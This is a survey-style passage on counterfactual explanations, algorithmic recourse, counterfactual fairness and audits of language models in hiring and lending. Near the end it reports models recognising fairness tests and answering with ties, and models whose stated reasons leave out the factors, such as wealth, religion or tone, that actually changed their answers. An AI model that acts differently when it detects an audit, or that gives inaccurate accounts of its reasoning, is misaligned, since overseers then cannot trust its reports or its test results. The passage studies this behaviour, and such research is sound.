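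*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) addresses uncertainty about the graph itself. In its example of a mortgage applicant, the data are equally consistent with savings reducing debt and with debt preventing saving. The least demanding action under each graph fails under the other. A slightly more demanding plan, which fixes both savings and debt at target values, works under both because it no longer matters which affects the other.

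Their program starts from a set of graphs that fit the data equally well, estimates equations for each, and searches for a plan that works under all the graphs or a chosen share of them. The table gives the results for 1,000 simulated people with 20 features each.

| The plan has to work under | People offered a plan | Plans that worked |
|---|---|---|
| all 20 graphs | 341 | 251 |
| at least 16 of the 20 graphs | 436 | 184 |

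With the weaker requirement, more people received advice but fewer succeeded, because the true graph could be among the four that a plan was allowed to ignore. All 436 plans had passed the program's final check. The available actions mattered even more in a simulated loan study with eight candidate graphs. The strict version found plans for 922 of 1,000 applicants when they could act directly on their savings, and for only 19 when they could not. Li and colleagues could count true successes only because they knew the equations of the simulated world, which a lender does not know.

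A plan can also work at first and later fail. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company whose model favours programmers with a master's degree or frequent contributions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Some tools generate daily contributions automatically, which raises an applicant's score without improving their skills. If many applicants use such tools, the company's next model will give no weight to GitHub activity, and later applicants who follow the same advice will gain nothing. Causal recourse does not prevent this, because it may recommend changing an effect of someone's ability rather than a cause. König and colleagues propose recommending only changes to causes, such as studying for the degree.

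In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead design the model and the advice together. They look for a model that would not change if the lender retrained it on people who had followed its advice. In their experiments on credit data, accounting for causal effects reduced the incentive to manipulate features that do not affect the ability to repay. But they too take the causal graph as given, and loan records alone rarely determine it.

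### Ceteris paribus profiles

Someone who only wants to know how the model behaves doesn't need this causal knowledge. They can vary one feature of an instance over its whole range while holding the others fixed, and plot the model's output. Researchers call this plot a *ceteris paribus* profile or an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. For the applicant with $25,000 in savings, the profile for salary is a straight line that crosses the lender's threshold at $100,000.

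A profile covers every value of a feature, so unlike a CXp it can show where a feature such as age stops helping an applicant and starts to count against her. But a profile can miss combinations of changes. If Alice were unemployed, all four of her profiles would be flat, because she would need two changes to get a loan.

Profiles are easy to misread when features vary together. Suppose that everyone in a lender's records has savings of exactly 30 per cent of salary. All three scoring rules in the table then give each person a score of 2.5 times their salary, so the records provide no basis for choosing between the rules.

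| Scoring rule | Effect of $1 more salary | Effect of $1 more savings | Score for $75,000 salary and $25,000 savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| salary + 5 × savings | +1 | +5 | 200,000 |
| 2.5 × salary | +2.5 | 0 | 187,500 |
| 4 × salary − 5 × savings | +4 | −5 | 175,000 |

A reader of the profiles would conclude that saving helps, makes no difference or does harm, depending on the rule. Each conclusion correctly describes its rule, but none is evidence about whether people who save more are better at repaying loans. Real features are rarely tied together so tightly, but the same problem arises wherever a profile passes through combinations of feature values that have few examples in the data, because the output there depends on how the model extrapolates. A partial dependence plot, which averages the profiles of many people, includes the same combinations.

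### Excluding impossible inputs

One remedy is to leave out combinations of feature values that cannot occur. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat a classifier as undefined on inputs that violate a stated constraint. An AXp then only has to guarantee the decision for the remaining inputs. For example, if doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the explanation "the patient takes A and does not take B" shrinks to "the patient takes A".

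In a longer example, a company decides which computer science graduates to interview based on the courses they took. One student took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic or knowledge representation, and the company invites him. If we ignore the university's rules, his only AXp is that he took probability and artificial intelligence and did not take logic. But probability is a prerequisite for artificial intelligence, so the fact that he took artificial intelligence and did not take logic is enough to explain the invitation.

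Gorji and Rubin prove that every AXp found without the constraint contains one that takes it into account, so constraints can shorten an explanation but never force a longer one. Existing tools can find the shorter explanations if we treat every impossible input as receiving the decision we are explaining. Assigning impossible inputs the opposite decision gives the longest explanations, because the listed values must then rule out those inputs too. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) studies the complexity of explanations that take constraints into account.

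A constraint can make CXps longer, because a CXp needs a possible instance with a different decision. In the earlier example where flats in the city centre can only be rented, ownership alone is not a CXp for Alice, but ownership and address together are. Alice also gains a second AXp, "not male and lives in the centre", since nobody in the centre owns property. The duality still holds, because her CXps, {gender} and {ownership, address}, are the minimal sets that share a feature with both of her AXps, {gender, ownership} and {gender, address}.

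The second AXp is correct but could mislead Alice, because the bank's rule ignores addresses. Her address appears only because it implies that she rents, so the explanation reflects both the bank's rule and the housing market. Discarding an explanation whenever another covers all the same possible instances and more would remove this one. Gorji and Rubin considered this requirement but did not adopt it, because it can also eliminate shorter explanations.

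Constraints cannot replace a causal model as a basis for advice. We can know that no owner lives in the centre without knowing whether Alice would move out to buy a flat or stay and keep renting.

### Are unrealistic inputs still informative?

Unrealistic inputs can also be worth keeping. A classifier computes an output for every input, and the dependence of savings on salary is a fact about the applicant's life, not part of the lender's formula. Raising the salary on the form while holding savings fixed therefore isolates how salary affects the formula's output.

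The three scoring rules give the same score to everyone who follows the usual pattern, but each gives a different score to the applicant with $2,500 in extra savings. Testing inputs that depart from the pattern would reveal this difference before she applies. Karimi and colleagues warn against using counterfactual explanations as advice, but consider them promising for auditing a model's robustness and fairness. They also note that people have used such explanations to uncover errors in personal records.

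The case is much weaker for combinations that no application could contain. Many programs represent the month by twelve yes-or-no features, exactly one of which should be "yes". The model would still produce an output for an application dated both March and April, but that output affects nobody, and no training example has such a date. Gorji and Rubin therefore require two classifiers that agree on every possible input to receive the same explanations. Without this requirement, a bank could alter its explanations by changing outputs that no applicant will receive. Popular tools do not meet it. According to Günther and colleagues, counterfactual explanations and SHAP scores are sensitive to how a model behaves on unrealistic data.

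It matters whether an unrealistic input is impossible or merely rare. A high earner with almost no savings is rare, but she may apply for a loan, and the model's output for her features will decide whether she gets it. Plausibility scores based on closeness to the training data do not make this distinction, since they penalise her application for being unusual.

### Backtracking counterfactuals

Editing an input ignores the equations that link its features, and an intervention overrides at least one of those equations. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) formalises another reading of the counterfactual, which keeps every equation and attributes the difference to changed background conditions.

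Suppose the applicant's savings had been $30,000 instead of $25,000. If an intervention had raised them, her salary would still be $75,000. On the backtracking reading, we ask how she would have got the extra money. She might have been thriftier on the same salary, she might have saved as usual on a salary of about $91,700, or her thrift and salary might both have been somewhat higher. The equations allow all of these, so von Kügelgen and colleagues add a probability distribution over alternative background conditions, which normally gives more weight to those close to the actual ones.

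The same method can explain a decision, by asking which features would most probably have been different if the lender had accepted the applicant. Write a for the change in U₁ and b for the change in U₂. Her salary then rises by a and her savings by 0.3a + b, so her total rises by 2.5a + 5b, which has to reach $25,000. If we assume independent normal distributions with standard deviations of $10,000 for a and $2,500 for b, the most probable alternative is the one that minimises

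(a / 10,000)² + (b / 2,500)²

The solution is a = $8,000 and b = $1,000. She would have earned $83,000 and saved $28,400. The next table compares this answer with the earlier ones, all of which bring her to exactly $225,000.

| Reading | What stays the same | Salary | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the salary | savings | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Edit the savings | salary | $75,000 | $30,000 |
| Intervene on salary | the savings equation and U₂ | $85,000 | $28,000 |
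| Backtrack from acceptance | both equations | $83,000 | $28,400 |

The backtracking answer describes the applicant she would most probably have been if the lender had accepted her. It is not a plan, because a raise of $8,000 would not be enough unless she also found another $1,000. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore recommend interventions for recourse and suggest backtracking for people who want to understand, contest or diagnose a decision. They review psychological experiments which suggest that people make a similar distinction. People are more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, and mostly do not when asked about its effects.

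Backtracking requires less causal knowledge, because it depends only on how the background conditions determine the features. If two features are always equal, one may copy the other, or both may copy a common cause. All these causal models give the same backtracking answers, so we cannot use them to tell which feature a person should change. The answers also depend on the chosen distribution. If the applicant's saving habits could hardly have been different, the most probable alternative has a salary closer to $85,000.

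Some questions have no backtracking answer. Suppose the authorities collect property tax from exactly those people who hold a title deed. Under that rule, no background conditions would give Alice a deed without a tax bill, but her bank's classifier would still return a decision for a form that listed one without the other.

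## Does changing only a protected feature reveal discrimination?

Alice would have got her loan if her form had described a man with the same job, tenancy and address. Gender is a protected feature, which means such decisions are not supposed to depend on it.

Liu and Lorini call a decision biased if some change to protected features alone would alter it. If c is the decision and N is the set of unprotected features, the condition is

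c and ⟨N⟩ not c

With gender and address treated as protected, N contains employment and ownership. Alice's rejection is therefore biased if the bank accepts somebody with the same employment and ownership as her, and it accepts Bob, who matches her on both.

They also prove that a decision is biased exactly when it has a CXp consisting only of protected features. If changing a set of protected features alters the decision, some minimal part of that set is a CXp. Conversely, by definition, changing the features in a CXp can alter the decision. For Alice, the CXp is {gender}. By the duality, a decision is also biased exactly when every AXp contains a protected feature, since otherwise the unprotected features alone would guarantee the decision.

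The definition applies to individual decisions, and most of the bank's decisions are unbiased. Gender matters only for applicants who have a job and rent, who make up four of the sixteen instances. Two of these are men, like Bob, and the bias is in their favour. Rejecting an unemployed woman who rents is not biased, because the bank would also reject an unemployed man who rents. One of her CXps is {employment, gender}, but this does not count as bias because employment is unprotected. If she found a job, she would be in Alice's position.

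### Proxies

If none of a classifier's decisions is biased, any two instances that differ only in protected features receive the same decision, so the classifier behaves exactly like one that never uses those features. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call not using protected features "fairness through unawareness". Its weakness is that other features can carry the same information as the protected ones.

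Suppose a bank never asks about ethnicity but rejects everyone from certain postcodes and accepts everyone else. If 80 per cent of minority applicants but only 10 per cent of other applicants live in those postcodes, the bank rejects the two groups at those rates. Yet changing an applicant's ethnicity and nothing else would never change a decision, even if the bank had chosen the postcodes to keep minorities out.

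Adding postcode to the list of protected features, as Liu and Lorini do with Alice's address, would expose this rule. But then an insurer that charges more in flood-prone areas would also count as biased. The list would also have to include every proxy, and some are hard to find. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence from nine AI models that a résumé's prose can reveal an applicant's demographic group even without identifying details.

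### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues propose a test that also changes whatever the protected feature causes. Using a structural causal model, we intervene on the protected feature and recompute everything that depends on it. The classifier is counterfactually fair if its prediction stays the same. Formally, for every prediction y and every possible value a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

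Here A is the protected feature, with actual value a, and X stands for the other features. U stands for the background conditions, and Ŷ_{A←a′} is the prediction after we set A to a′. The right-hand side still conditions on A = a because it concerns the same person, whose background conditions we infer from their actual features. The definition uses probabilities because those features may not determine the background conditions exactly.

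One of their examples is a car insurer that cannot observe how aggressively people drive. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. We can put numbers on this with an equation from the same paper, X = A + U, where X is how red the car is, A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and U is aggressiveness. A member of the group with U = 1 drives a car with X = 2. The table shows her premium under two pricing rules.

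| Premium | Actual (A = 1, X = 2) | Change only her race (A = 0, X = 2) | Change her race and recompute the car (A = 0, X = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| X − A | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first rule does not use race, so it passes the all-else-equal test. But it is not counterfactually fair, because she pays extra for belonging to a group that likes red cars. The second rule uses race only to remove the effect of that preference. Since X − A = U, it charges only for aggressiveness, which makes it counterfactually fair. But it fails the all-else-equal test, because someone outside the group with an equally red car would have to be a more aggressive driver and would pay more.

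Counterfactual fairness gives the more sensible results here, because we have assumed that race has nothing to do with accidents. The matter is less clear when the protected feature affects the outcome that the classifier predicts. Suppose prejudiced employers refuse to hire qualified members of a group, who then default on loans more often because they have no income. Even a lender that predicted every default correctly would not be counterfactually fair, since some of these applicants would have had jobs and repaid their loans if they had belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence, because the applicants default as a result of being punished for something outside their control. One could reply that the employers are at fault, not the lender. Some variants of the definition accommodate this reply by counting only certain causal pathways as unfair.

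Counterfactual fairness can also make predictions less accurate. Kusner and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of US law students, using a survey of 21,790 people. To make the predictions fair, they estimated each student's earlier grades and entrance exam score from race and sex, then used only the differences between the actual and estimated values as inputs. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the features and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. The predictions are fair only if the assumed causal model is correct, which Kusner and colleagues acknowledge even experiments generally cannot confirm.

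### Can race or gender change on its own?

Both tests assume that a person's race or gender could have been different while at least some other facts stayed the same. US courts reason similarly. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2020 Supreme Court decision on workplace discrimination, which said the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

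Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that race is not a single trait that can be changed while everything else stays the same. The title refers to a comedy sketch in which Murphy, made up as a white man, gets a newspaper for free. Kohler-Hausmann starts from social constructivism, the view that racial categories are products of history and social practice rather than biology. On this view, slavery, segregation and unequal schooling helped make race what it is, so removing their effects would not leave race behind as a separate trait.

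It is hard to say what counts as keeping everything else equal. Suppose a researcher gives a Black applicant and a white applicant the same high-school diploma. Many US cities have segregated and unequal schools, so an employer may assume that the two diplomas represent different educations. If the researcher specifies a well-known, mostly white school for both, the employer may make other assumptions about how the Black applicant got in. Similarly, if a man and a woman apply for a job in identical skirts, the employer will interpret the man's skirt differently from the woman's.

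Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply the objection to algorithms. They consider the claim that a rejected loan applicant, Nora, would have got her loan if she were not Latina. Checking this claim requires comparing her with a Nora who differs only in race. Some philosophers deny that races exist, and on their view there is nothing to change. If race is a social construction, we cannot separate Nora's race from the rest of her life. Kasirzadeh and Smart suspect that the comparison makes sense only if race is a biological attribute, a view they reject as scientifically outdated. They also doubt that we can objectively decide which non-Latina Nora is most similar to the real one.

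### Changing the record instead of the person

The usual reply is that an employer responds to what a résumé contains, so we only need to know how the employer would have treated Nora after seeing a different signal of race. We don't have to imagine a different Nora. Weinberger (2023) defends a version of this reply in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. If a candidate had lived her whole life as a member of another race, she might never have applied for the job, so what would have happened to her in that life does not tell us whether this employer discriminated.

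Kusner and colleagues likewise describe swapping names as a change to "race perception". Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people disagree about what they are perceiving. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call the perception view the predominant one in research on causal inference, and point out that studies relying on this view could establish or discredit claims of discrimination in court.

The reply is especially strong for a classifier like the one at Alice's bank. Her form has an entry for gender, and changing it leaves the other three entries unchanged. Anyone who can run the classifier can see that the decision changes, without a theory of gender or any idea what Alice's life would have been like as a man. Counterfactual fairness can't be defended this way, because applying it requires working out how the rest of her record would have been different.

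But part of the objection still holds. Editing an entry for freckles might also change a decision, but Kohler-Hausmann argues that disliking freckles is merely an odd preference. To call a decision discriminatory, we need to know what a category means in a particular society and why it is wrong to treat people differently because of it. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that comparing matched candidates can provide evidence of discrimination, but argues that the comparison persuades people because they already believe that candidates with those credentials deserve equal treatment, not because it isolates race. Weinberger agrees that whether something counts as a signal of race depends partly on social and moral questions.

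Mossé and colleagues try to preserve the idea that race itself can be a cause. They compare race to the colour red. A bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object because the object is red, even though nobody can make an object red without giving it a particular shade. A change of race likewise has to consist of changes to more specific features. A researcher must state which ones, and different choices can lead to different conclusions about whether discrimination occurred.

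### Name-swapping audits

Résumés rarely state a person's race, so researchers who test for discrimination usually change the name. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Researchers now run similar audits on large language models, which some employers use to screen applicants.

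In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) created pairs of fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real US job postings and asked models whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. Both candidates in a pair had the same education and work history. The gender comparison covered 13 models, with 48,048 pairs per model. The table shows five of these models, and its last column is calculated from the published counts.

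| Model | Men's callback rate minus women's (percentage points) | Pairs where only the man got a callback | Pairs where only the woman did | Share of pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +1.92 | 1,750 | 827 | 5.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | −5.80 | 1,137 | 3,926 | 10.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash (2025) | −0.03 | 1,873 | 1,886 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | +0.11 | 1,738 | 1,684 | 7.1% |
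| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | −0.18 | 499 | 586 | 2.3% |

Only the oldest model significantly favoured men. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, and two showed no significant gap. In a separate comparison of 14 models by race, gaps ranged from 2.12 points in favour of white-sounding names to 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding names. Again, only the oldest model significantly favoured white-sounding names.

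Liu and Lorini's definition concerns individual decisions, so the last column is closer to it than the average gap. Gemini-2.5-flash called back men and women at almost the same rate, yet it made different decisions in nearly 8 per cent of pairs. Kusner and colleagues warned that an average effect of zero could conceal strong discrimination against half the people and in favour of the other half. However, gender may not have caused every difference. Two women's names might also lead to different decisions, and a language model can answer the same request differently on different occasions. Separating these causes would require swapping names within each gender and repeating identical requests.

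An audit that finds no gap is also hard to interpret. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests concerned jobs, loans and emergency medical care, and used names to signal race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the callback gap was 0.2 percentage points, while the models shortlisted 56 per cent of candidates overall. When Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the data, their method recovered a large one almost in full but could not reliably distinguish the two smallest from zero.

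The models also detected that they were being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked them to rank candidates with identical qualifications, the models always returned a tie, even if the candidates differed only in a hobby. When asked later what such a request was for, the models classified it as a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on candidates whose qualifications also varied. In those rankings, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic difference they measured. The researchers conclude that an audit certifies only the interface and wording it tests.

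Results can also depend on which signals of gender the researcher changes. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and had five models estimate a salary for each, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent. But the versions also described the candidates differently, for example as "technical" if male and "understanding" if female.

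Keita and colleagues therefore varied the description separately on 300 résumés, using four models. When they held the description fixed, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three models in the recruiter role and in one in the expert role. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

Changing only the name, title and pronouns is an all-else-equal test. But earlier research found that letters of recommendation tend to describe men and women in different terms. If we treat the description as a consequence of gender, changing it too is closer to a test of counterfactual fairness. This test is only rough, because Keita and colleagues took the wording from lists generated by a language model rather than from a causal model of how people write.

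The two audits also found opposite gender gaps for GPT-4o-mini. It favoured women by 1.85 points in the callback audit by Gao and colleagues, but when Keita and colleagues tested it as a recruiter, it estimated $899 more for men on average. The audits used different résumés, signals and questions, so both results can be correct.

Names can also signal more than race or gender. *AgentFairBench* (2026) had two models judge names presented alone. One model judged Hispanic-sounding names to belong to foreign-born people in 70 per cent of ratings, and the other did so in 100 per cent, compared with at most 10 per cent for Black- and white-sounding names. A gap between a model's decisions for Hispanic and white names might therefore partly reflect how it treats immigrants.

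If changing the name on a résumé reliably changes the decision, that single pair of résumés proves that the model's decisions can depend on the name. But swapping names cannot reveal proxies, because the rest of the résumé stays the same. Suppose a model rejects everyone who has spent two years out of work, and more women than men have done so to care for children. Both résumés in each pair would have the same employment history and receive the same decision, so the audit would show no gap.

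## Do comparisons work for language models that classify text?

A name-swapping audit changes a few words of a résumé and leaves the rest alone. This works because the researchers decide beforehand which words signal the feature they want to change. Most text doesn't come divided into features. When a language model labels a film review as positive or negative, for example, or judges a loan application written as a letter, nobody has listed what should stay the same.

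### What is the smallest change to a sentence?

Suppose a classifier labels the review "It is not a good film" negative, but labels both of these versions positive:

- "It is a good film"
- "It is not a bad film"

The first version deletes "not" and the second replaces "good" with "bad", so each is one word away from the original. If we count characters, the second is closer, because it takes three edits and the first takes four, including the deleted space. Hamming distance does not apply to the first version, because it has fewer words than the original and the positions no longer line up.

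Treating each word as a feature does not solve the problem, because a CXp contains only features that the original already has. A variant such as "It is not only a good film" could change the label by adding a word.

Changing one word can also alter several properties. Replacing "not a good film" with "not a bad film" reverses the verdict but also weakens it, since the new phrase is faint praise. Longer rewrites change even more. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to make negative film reviews positive and change nothing else. One reviewer had joked that they kept expecting the cast's acting instructors to break in and apologise. In the rewrite, the instructors had "crafted such unique performances", which removed the joke as well as the complaint. GPT-4o also nearly always corrected typos, so if another model scores the rewritten text higher, the reason could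 be the sentiment or the spelling.

One remedy for unwanted changes in a rewrite is to rewrite the text twice. For example, a negative review with typos becomes a positive one without typos, and then a negative one, still without typos. Comparing the two rewrites removes the effect of the spelling. This works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions on average, and if their effect on the score adds to the effect of sentiment. The result is an average over many texts, so it does not explain an individual decision.

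Some properties tend to change together even when the editor makes no mistakes. *CausaLM* (2020) discusses texts in which the choice of politician affects the choice of adjectives. Changing the politician and keeping the adjectives is a *ceteris paribus* comparison, while letting the adjectives change with the politician is *mutatis mutandis*. An editor who is told only to "change the politician" has to choose between them.

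The smallest edit may also produce bad English. In an example from *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), a minimal edit turned a hostile review into one that praised the film as a "loose collection of intelligible analogies". The paper proposes keeping the topic words, such as "movie" and "plot devices", and having a language model write a new sentence around them. These larger rewrites changed the sentiment more reliably.

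### iFlip

Researchers now usually ask a large language model to write the counterfactual text. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, built a program called iFlip that repeats the request until the edit works:

1. A large language model edits the text, aiming for a given label.
2. The program submits the new text to the classifier and stops if the classifier assigns that label.
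3. Otherwise, the language model receives feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that a tool such as SHAP ranks as important, or the language model's criticism of its own edit.

Wang and colleagues measure validity by the share of texts whose label changes, and minimality by semantic similarity. A separate program turns the original text and the edited text into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is at most 1.

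The classifier in the main experiments was BERT, a much older and smaller language model. The next table compares a single request for a minimal edit with iFlip using written criticism. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the edits in both cases. In the inference task, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Text edited | Label changed, single request | Label changed, iFlip | Similarity, single request | Similarity, iFlip |
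|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92% | 99.6% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| News articles, by topic | 42% | 90% | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Inference, first sentence | 40% | 57% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Inference, second sentence | 53% | 68% | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Film reviews are the easiest case because a few opinion words often determine the label. Turning a business story into a sports story requires changing its subject, so the new text is less similar to the original. Across all the tests, iFlip changed the label 79 per cent more often, in relative terms, than three earlier methods, and its texts were 5 per cent less similar to the originals. Failed edits can still score high on similarity, because a text that hardly changes scores close to 1 whether or not its label changes.

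Much of the improvement comes from checking and retrying rather than from the feedback. With a smaller language model, a single request changed the label of 31 per cent of news articles. Retrying without feedback raised this to 74 per cent, and retrying with written criticism did no better. Retrying with feedback that pointed to randomly chosen words raised it to 79 per cent. Stopping at the first success also helped, because later edits sometimes changed the label back.

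Three people rated counterfactuals for ten news articles on a six-point scale. They gave iFlip average scores of 5.1 for how fully the text explained the decision, 5.1 for overall satisfaction and 4.8 for feasibility. The two earlier methods scored between 2.7 and 3.4. Those methods often changed only some mentions of a person or company, which left the article inconsistent. The study is too small to show much beyond the fact that people notice such inconsistencies.

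A text that passes iFlip's check is a counterfactual point, but another may be closer to the original. No solver can search all possible sentences to find one.

### Can a model state its own counterfactuals?

A language model can also be asked what would have changed its decision. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes an early test of such answers. The model is asked to edit the input so that its own answer would change, and the edited text is then submitted in a new conversation to see whether its answer does change. The reliability of these explanations depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

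This shows whether the edit works, but not whether it is minimal. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured both using tables. They chose two to four features for each of three tasks: predicting whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. They wrote a short description for every combination of values, about 1,600 to 1,920 per task, and recorded each model's answer to each. They could then look up the closest description that received the other answer, as with the table for Alice's bank.

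When simply asked for a counterfactual, most of the seven models nearly always gave one that worked, but it changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time. On the three tasks, its edits exceeded the smallest working one by 16, 42 and 50 per cent of the greatest possible distance. When asked how a cheap house could have been an expensive one, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46 per cent of the time. This answer is true but reveals almost nothing about where the model's boundary between cheap and expensive lies.

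When asked for the smallest change that would alter the decision, the models often made changes that were too small. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97 to 36 per cent. The successful edits were close to minimal, but across all models and tasks only 15 per cent of answers exactly matched a closest counterfactual, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any task.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the failed edits. The models' answers were consistent enough to predict, since 91 per cent of one model's failed edits still failed under all fifty rewordings of the question. At least one model, o3, could also handle the distance measure, picking the closest of four descriptions every time. But in thirty reasoning traces from another model, they found no attempt to predict its own answer to the edited description. Telling that model to do so raised its success rate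 only from 21 to 23 per cent.

Later work found better results for larger models but did not settle the question of minimality. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from two older families on film reviews and inference. With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points. Having the models name the key evidence before editing it made the edits smaller and increased their overlap with the words that human annotators had marked. But these edits worked less often, so an edit that looks like a better explanation can describe the model less accurately.

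Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to make a small, realistic change to a medical exam case that would make a specific different answer correct. Only 25 per cent of 900 attempts succeeded. In one success, doubling a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms doubled the correct dose of heparin. In one failure, a model changed a patient with bowel disease from a man to a woman, but its answer stayed the same. The best model answered 87 per cent of the original questions correctly but succeeded in only 63 per cent of its edits. Two of the six models also judged whether the changes were realistic, and no clinician checked their judgements.

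Predicting the effect of a given edit is easier than inventing an edit, and training improves these predictions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the measured results of thousands of edits to prompts. They then tested the models on kinds of questions not used in training, such as who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. The user had added an opinion, and the model had to predict whether removing it would change the verdict. Both models improved substantially and came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which, as an outside observer, read the same conversations. A model trained on another model's behaviour also predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did. The models therefore seem to have learned about themselves from the evidence rather than by introspection.

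An unreliable counterfactual is a small problem for anyone who can run the model again, because they can submit the edited text and see whether the classification changes as predicted. It is dangerous for someone who has only the model's answer, such as a doctor who asks what blood pressure would have counted as low risk.

### Testing a stated reason

Explanations from language models contain reasons more often than counterfactuals. To test a reason, researchers change a factor that the explanation includes or omits and see whether the model's answer changes.

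In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words into inputs to test whether models' explanations left out words that had changed their answers. One model first answered that a description of a musician in a black suit neither implied nor contradicted the sentence "A tall person in a suit". When they changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model answered that the two contradicted each other, but its explanation was that "a man is not a tall person", which didn't mention the new word. For the worst-performing type of model on each of three datasets, they found such a case for 37 to 59 per cent of inputs.

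What a result shows depends on whether the model cited the factor.

| | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The model cited the factor | The factor can make a difference, as stated, but others may matter too | The factor made no difference on its own, but may still be part of what guarantees the answer |
| The model left the factor out | The explanation is incomplete, if the edit changed nothing else | No evidence for or against the explanation |

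The top right cell is easy to misread. A model might apply the rule of Alice's bank to a woman who rents and has no job. It could then correctly say that her unemployment guaranteed the rejection, even though she would still be rejected if she had a job. The test refutes only the claim that having a job would have changed the answer.

The bottom right cell is just as limited. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which applies the insertion test to newer systems, notes that an unchanged label gives no information about whether the explanation is faithful. Inserting another word, or the same word elsewhere, might have changed the label. A language model's answers also vary by chance, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive.

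Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, therefore collected 50 answers to each version of a question and changed whole concepts instead of single words. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined. Its explanations always cited the tasks the men were doing, which had almost no effect on the answer, and never mentioned their wealth, which had a large effect. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, GPT-4o often named the man who had asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Apparently the references to wealth, and not only the ambiguity, had kept it from naming anyone.

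Choosing which omitted factors to test is hard because a text has so many. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a few inputs and propose factors, which they then tested on up to 2,500 cases per task. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as decisive in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. It cited religion in only 12 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. Two other models favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, and usually did not cite the tone. An application form like Alice's has no entry for tone, so an audit that changes one entry at a time could not have found this bias.

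These results depend on each edit changing only the factor being tested. A quality check removed 42 per cent of the proposed factors, but Arcuschin and colleagues accept that some edits which changed other things too may have passed.

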